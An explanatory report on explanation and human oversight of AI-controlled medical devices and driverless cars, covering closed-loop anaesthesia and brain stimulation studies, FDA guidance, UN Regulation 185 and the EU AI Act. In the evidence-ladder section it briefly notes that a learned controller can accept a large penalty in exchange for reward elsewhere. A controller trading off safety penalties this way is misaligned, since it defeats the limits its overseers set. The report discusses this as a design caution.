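Neither an anaesthetist nor a patient can approve every adjustment. The propofol controller made 720 decisions an hour, and a stimulator that adjusts every two seconds would make 43,200 a day. The anaesthetist can watch the patient and switch to manual control, and usually has minutes to do so. Someone with a brain implant has no one watching them at home. They may feel a tremor return, but they could miss a gradual change in their speech, and they may be asleep or driving when something goes wrong. Because clinicians attended all of Gao's sessions, the results do not show how safe the learned policy would be without them.

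One argument for explanation is that it lets clinicians actually supervise a system they would otherwise supervise only in name. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, write that a clinician who sees a risk score without a reason can only trust it blindly or ignore it. An anaesthetist who sees only an infusion rate is in much the same position.

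Suppose a patient is properly anaesthetised at a BIS of 50, but facial muscle activity contaminates the signal and the monitor displays 75. The controller responds by giving propofol at its maximum rate of 60 milligrams a minute.

| What the display shows | What the anaesthetist can conclude |
|---|---|
| "6 ml/min" | the dose is high |
| "6 ml/min because BIS is 75 and the target is 50" | the patient seems to be waking, and the controller is responding correctly |
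| the same message, with the raw brain signal, muscle activity and blood pressure | the reading may be false |

The message in the second row is faithful, but it makes supervision worse by giving the anaesthetist a good reason to approve an overdose. The extra measurements in the third row give them grounds to doubt it. If they take 70 seconds to notice, check and stop the pump, the patient receives 70 milligrams. After two minutes it would be 120, close to the dose that puts many adults to sleep. The anaesthetist could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real awakening as a false reading, so the extra measurements have to be good enough to tell the two apart.

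The argument therefore holds only if a supervisor is present and the explanation helps them check the input. A fixed upper limit on stimulation protects the wearer of a brain implant better than a message nobody reads. The argument also lacks direct evidence, as Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial that tested whether adding explanations to an AI system changed patients' outcomes around surgery. They add that clinicians already rely on BIS monitors without seeing how they work.

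### What clinicians wanted to know

For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland. The interviews were open-ended, so the numbers below count only the people who raised a point, and others may have agreed with it.

| Point raised | Clinicians |
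|---|---|
| concerns about the output, such as its safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| little value in technical details of the algorithm | 9 |
| charts or statistics help in understanding the training data | 9 |
| AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| clear safety limits on what the device can do | 7 |
| doubts that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| interest in formal explanation methods, such as rankings of influences | 3 |

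The clinicians cared less about how the algorithm worked than about whether the data suited their patients and whether the device could do something dangerous, for example while the patient was driving. These priorities fit the example of the false BIS reading fairly well. Three clinicians wanted access to the raw data, which the anaesthetist in that example also needs.

Many also trusted a system more when it agreed with their own clinical reasoning. This is understandable but risky, because a false reading can produce a decision that looks sensible. By contrast, one participant described an algorithm that had found that a hormone level predicted patients' outcomes, when the hormone was only a sign that very sick patients were taking a certain drug. The data scientist had liked the result, but the participant called it clinical nonsense. Another participant said engineers need to understand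 the algorithm even if doctors do not, because someone has to repair it.

Developers seldom use formal explanation methods either. For *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026) searched five databases in January 2025 and analysed 161 studies of closed-loop systems that used AI or other complex algorithms. Only 14, or 9 per cent, used an explanation method, most often a ranking of inputs by importance. Several of those explained a prediction, such as the risk of complications after surgery, rather than an adjustment by the device. Some of the 161 studies reported that the limited memory, power and computing capacity of implants restricts the use of such methods.

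The problem is probably a little less serious than the 9 per cent figure suggests. The review excluded simple threshold rules, which need no separate explanation method, and 30 of the studies it included used a linear technique that an expert can interpret fairly directly.

### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance for manufacturers. It covers devices such as automated anaesthesia machines and insulin pumps. Parts of it may apply to brain stimulators, but the FDA says implants can raise further questions, such as the effects of long-term use.

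On design, the FDA recommends that manufacturers study how patients differ, how one patient changes over time, and what can disturb the sensor. It suggests limiting the rate of drug delivery and the total dose, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. Moore's controller had a maximum rate, but its published design describes no limit on the total dose.

If the device detects a fault, it should alert the user and switch to a fallback mode, such as the preset doses an insulin pump returns to when its readings stop. Manufacturers should consider how long users take to react and check that users can do what the fallback requires. If the instructions rely on a person to recognise danger and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This is close to the test for human review, but it uses measured times instead of assumed ones.

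Manufacturers can use simulated patients to supplement or sometimes replace animal and clinical studies. The FDA says the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and recommends checking models against independent data. Moore and colleagues evaluated their policy on a more varied version of the model they had trained it on, and acknowledged they had not verified those variations.

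User training should cover the device's limits and how to take over from it. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency in practice sessions, so they learn to question the device.

The FDA asks for "operational transparency", which means that users can understand, supervise and program the device in each of its modes. The display should show how much drug or energy the device has delivered, and why it has changed mode. This matters because, as the FDA points out, a closed-loop device can hold a measurement steady while the patient gets worse, so the alarm that would normally warn staff never sounds. The FDA also recommends a warning when a device stays at its maximum rate for longer than expected, which could alert the anaesthetist to the false BIS reading.

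The guidance recommends detailed logs so that investigators can find the cause of a failure, but it does not call for a reason for every dose. Its only specific advice on machine learning is that manufacturers should describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the data represent the intended patients.

### Both studies on the evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, September 2026) arranges the evidence for a learned medical policy in six stages. Zhao warns against treating a high score on past data as proof of better care. Zhao does not grade the two brain studies, but their published details suggest which stage each has reached.

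| Rung | Question | Propofol study | Stimulation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the problem match clinical reality? | partly: the reward counts only BIS error | partly: the reward omits symptoms |
| 2. Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | hardly applies, as training was simulated | fairly well, thanks to random strengths |
| 3. Estimation | Is the policy likely to do better? | 1,000 virtual patients | a response model for each participant |
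| 4. Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | simulated pain, noise and varied patients | some variation in activity and medication |
| 5. Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | 15 healthy volunteers, no surgery | four patients in short, supervised sessions |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | no evidence | no evidence |

Both studies reached only the lower part of the fifth rung. The stimulation study is strongest on the second rung because it chose stimulation strengths at random, which keeps a policy from mistaking the effect of illness for the effect of treatment. A policy trained on ordinary hospital records can make that mistake, because sicker patients get different treatment for reasons the records may not contain.

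Zhao also advises against relying only on a large penalty to prevent an unacceptable action, because a controller can learn to accept the penalty in exchange for reward elsewhere. The stimulation controller followed this principle, since it could not exceed the doctor's setting whatever the reward.

To prevent exaggerated claims, Zhao proposes an "evidence card" for each study that states the highest rung reached, who can override the policy, and when the policy becomes unacceptable. The stimulation study's card would show that "clinical trials" meant a few hours per person with experts present. It would also help define the next test, which now has to compare a learned stimulator with both the threshold rule and continuous stimulation, over weeks at home, with symptoms as the main outcome.

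## The UN rules for driverless vehicles and the EU AI Act

Zhao's proposed evidence card is voluntary, but makers of driverless vehicles in much of the world will soon be legally required to produce far more evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). These rules allow a car to drive unsupervised if the manufacturer has shown that it is safe enough. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI in many fields including medicine, also requires evidence in advance, but it adds a requirement that people be able to oversee the system while it runs.

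### Where and when the UN rules apply

Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 is a template for national law in countries such as the United States, Canada and China, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States almost certainly won't copy GTR 26 into its own regulations.

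Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including systems that may ask a person to take over. They do not cover Tesla's supervised system, which RDW approved. They also rule out cars that keep learning on the road.

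### What a manufacturer has to do

The rules set few numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service.

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and reducing risks, from design and suppliers to cars already on the road. Auditors check the procedures and whether staff follow them. Uber's written ban on phones in its test cars would have looked adequate, but an auditor who asked how often managers watched the cabin video might have discovered before the Tempe crash that they seldom did.

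Evidence about the vehicle itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible, for example by staging a simulated event on a track and comparing the results. If the simulated car stops 1.4 metres before a dummy and the real car stops 0.4 metres before it, the simulator overestimates the gap by a metre. Engineers must correct this error before they rely on thousands of similar runs. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

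Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the intended conditions among the reportable events. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anything, so the authority might learn of a fault like that late unless the manufacturer treats breaking a traffic law as a safety event. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) also emphasises the period after cars enter service, and describes the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

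### A small safety case

A safety case for a whole car contains many claims, but one claim about braking can show how the structured argument works. The figures are illustrative and assume the same brakes as the earlier pedestrian example.

The claim is that on a dry street, at 50 km/h, the car stops for anyone who comes into view at least 20 metres ahead. The argument is the stopping-distance formula from the runtime monitor, with 0.05 seconds for detection and 0.3 for the brakes:

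13.89 × (0.05 + 0.3) + 13.89² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 18.6 metres

That leaves 1.4 metres to spare, which the car covers in a tenth of a second. Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| the software detects the person within 0.05 s | 3,000 simulated encounters and 300 on a track, none detected late | few at night, none with someone pushing a bicycle |
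| the brakes reach 7 m/s² after 0.3 s | 200 stops on a track | all on dry asphalt with new tyres |
| nothing delays the braking command | software review and replayed drives | a later update could add a delay |
| the person is 20 m away or more | none, because this is a condition of the claim | people also step out at 5 or 10 m |

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000, provided the encounters resemble real ones.

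Engineers can use the gaps to decide what to work on. On the wet road from the runtime monitor example, the car would need 29 metres to stop, but the manufacturer could make it slow to 40 km/h in the rain, which would cut the distance to just over 19 metres. Engineers can also act on the gap about updates. If an engineer later adds the 0.2-second check against false alarms, the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. Because the argument is written down, a colleague can see before the update is released that the change breaks the claim.

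Closing the last gap requires a separate claim about how fast the car should pass a parked van. Sidley quotes draft provisions of GTR 26 under which the system "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. A manufacturer could write an excellent case for emergency braking and still leave out the approach speed, which was the main open question in Santa Monica.

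### Objections to safety cases

The manufacturer chooses the claims in its safety case, and the case can look complete even if it omits a danger that nobody thought of. In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was "safe anyway". The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

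The UN rules partly address this. Regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). How well that works will depend on whether the authority has staff who can identify conditions the manufacturer missed.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American carmakers' group, supported the adoption of GTR 26 but told NHTSA that any judgement of a company's processes depends on who makes it, even when the reviewer comes from outside the company. It also objected that the draft gives no threshold for "sufficient" validation. In the braking example, for instance, nothing in the rules settles whether 1 failure in 1,000 is good enough.

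The group also objects that stopping distances and other people's unpredictable behaviour make the ban on causing collisions unachievable. This objection is weaker, because if someone runs out five metres ahead of a car that was driving sensibly, the car has arguably not caused the collision.

### The competent and careful driver

The nearest thing to an overall pass mark is the requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In one British government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured this standard and 39 per cent opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). People in later workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Some respondents to a call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others pointed out that it is higher than the average driver's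 standard.

Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lets the manufacturer choose its method, which it must explain, and does not presume that any one approach is better. A British proposal in the same document names two approaches. A manufacturer can compare the car with a reference driver, as Waymo does with its model driver, or check it against a list of behaviours expected of a good driver.

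The result can depend on the choice. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and the car hits them at 42 km/h because it was slow to detect them.

| Standard | What that driver would have done | Does the car pass? |
|---|---|---|
| reference driver who responds in 1 s | hit the pedestrian at 46 km/h | yes |
| reference driver who responds in 0.75 s | hit the pedestrian at 39 km/h | no |
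| careful driver who passes the van at 30 km/h and responds in 1 s | stopped 4 m short | no |

Changing the assumed reaction time by a quarter of a second reverses the result, and both reference drivers allow a collision that slower driving would have prevented. An authority would do well to ask for both approaches. It may have to make that choice without official guidance, because the forum will not vote on the final document before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could have been in force for two months by then.

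### What the data recorder keeps

Every vehicle under the rules must carry a data recorder. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the recorder shows whether the automated system was in control, which helps to settle who is liable, and that it stores more detailed data over time after a triggering event. In April the drafters agreed to make camera images mandatory, from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the wording for Regulation 185), and a proposal in May would do the same for GTR 26. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data in a standard format, along with the information needed to interpret it.

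Seven seconds of data would have covered the 5.6 seconds in which the Uber car tracked Elaine Herzberg. In Santa Monica, at 17 mph, it would have covered the last 53 metres, enough to show the queue of cars and the girl, but perhaps not the school entrance where the car had just stopped. NHTSA asked Waymo for 30 seconds. To find out why the car acted, investigators would also need its predictions and planned path, or the software itself so that they could rerun it.

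### Which machines the AI Act reaches

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. AI that affects safety in a regulated product also counts if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections, with medical devices in Section A and motor vehicles in Section B. The table shows which of the three articles most relevant to explanation and intervention apply to each group.

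| | Medical devices | Motor vehicles | Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | from 2 August 2028 | not directly | from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | from 2 August 2028 | not directly | from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | no | no | yes, except critical infrastructure |

Under Article 2, almost none of the Act applies to vehicles. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, vehicle law will include matching requirements "in due course", with no date. For now, the EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and Regulation 185 should soon be added to them.

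A medical device must also contain AI for the Act to apply. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably excludes today's defibrillators and may exclude insulin pumps with a simple PID controller. A learned rhythm detector or dosing policy would count as AI.

### Article 13 and explanation in advance

Under Article 13, the company that supplies a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital. Someone who wears an insulin pump at home is not a deployer, so the company has no direct duty to them under Article 13, although medical device law requires instructions for users.

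Most of Article 13 concerns those instructions. They must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, the arrangements for human oversight and how to read its logs. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The maker of a defibrillator that uses machine learning could therefore probably comply by stating how often the detector misses a lethal rhythm, which patients took part in the tests and which signals cause errors, without explaining any particular shock. This would be a global explanation, given in advance, similar to what the German and Swiss clinicians wanted to know about brain stimulators.

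### Article 14 and a device that acts in seconds

Article 14 is harder to satisfy. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that stops it in a safe state.

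A manufacturer could replace the defibrillator's written rule with a learned detector. About 15 seconds pass between the start of the dangerous rhythm and the shock, the patient is probably unconscious, and nobody can reverse a shock. Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices, so no court has had to decide what it means in such a case, and its text can be read in several ways.

On a strict reading, someone must be able to override each shock. The article mentions overriding an output separately from stopping the system, which suggests an off switch is not enough. But no implant could meet this requirement. Patients would have to do without a learned detector even if a randomised trial had shown it saved lives. The words "appropriate and proportionate" would also have very little effect.

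On a more flexible reading, oversight is something a clinic does over months. Cardiologists read the stored recordings, change the settings and turn off treatments that do harm. A magnet held over the chest also serves as a kind of stop button, since it suspends shocks from most implanted defibrillators. It comes too late to prevent the first wrong shock but can prevent later ones. The requirement that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use supports this reading.

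Relying on built-in limits alone for human oversight would make Article 14 redundant, because the Act's articles on risk management and robustness already call for such safeguards. Manufacturers might argue that the limits count as oversight because people chose them, and the Act's preamble does mention operational constraints that the system cannot override, but limits do not provide a person to oversee the system.

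Oversight by a clinic, combined with built-in limits, seems the most sensible interpretation, but a company could describe almost any dashboard as oversight. Applying the test for human review would make this interpretation stricter. The manufacturer would list the errors the device can make, measure whether a real overseer notices and corrects each one before it causes harm, and rely on limits and trials for errors the overseer doesn't correct in time. In its guidance, the FDA already asks for similar measurements when a manufacturer counts on a person to step in.

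"Safe state" needs interpretation too. A switched-off defibrillator will not treat the next fibrillation, an insulin pump that stops completely lets ketones build up, and a car that cuts its controls at 50 km/h becomes more dangerous. For these machines, stopping has to mean switching to a simpler mode, such as the pump's preset doses.

### Why Article 86 leaves out the defibrillator and the car

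Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them. The right applies only if a deployer made the decision on the basis of the system's output, the system is listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover AI systems for critical infrastructure, including those that manage road traffic.

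The link to Annex III makes sense for the cases the drafters seem to have had in mind, such as a bank refusing a loan or an employer rejecting an applicant. In these cases an organisation has made a decision that the person may want to contest, and the preamble describes the explanation as a basis for exercising their rights. A defibrillator's shock and a driverless taxi's collision with a pedestrian are different, because no hospital or taxi company decided that they should happen.

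It is still odd that a person could ask an ambulance service to explain an AI system's part in giving their emergency call a low priority, but would have no right under Article 86 to ask why a learned defibrillator had shocked them unnecessarily. They would have to rely on their doctors, the manufacturer or a court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, should help because it lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence to a claimant with a plausible case.

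### What the 2026 amendment changed

The July amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The equivalent date for Annex III uses is now 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the Annex III classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86.

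The AI Act's duties on medical devices could shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers may skip parts of Articles 9 to 15, including those on transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), because product law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving medical devices too, as part of a separate revision of medical device law. If that proposal becomes law, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to an insulin pump with learned control software, just as they do not apply directly to a driverless car.

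A company that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the new duties, until it makes a significant change to the design. A new network with a different structure would presumably count as a significant change. Retraining the existing network on new data can change how a device treats patients just as much, but it is less clear whether that would count.
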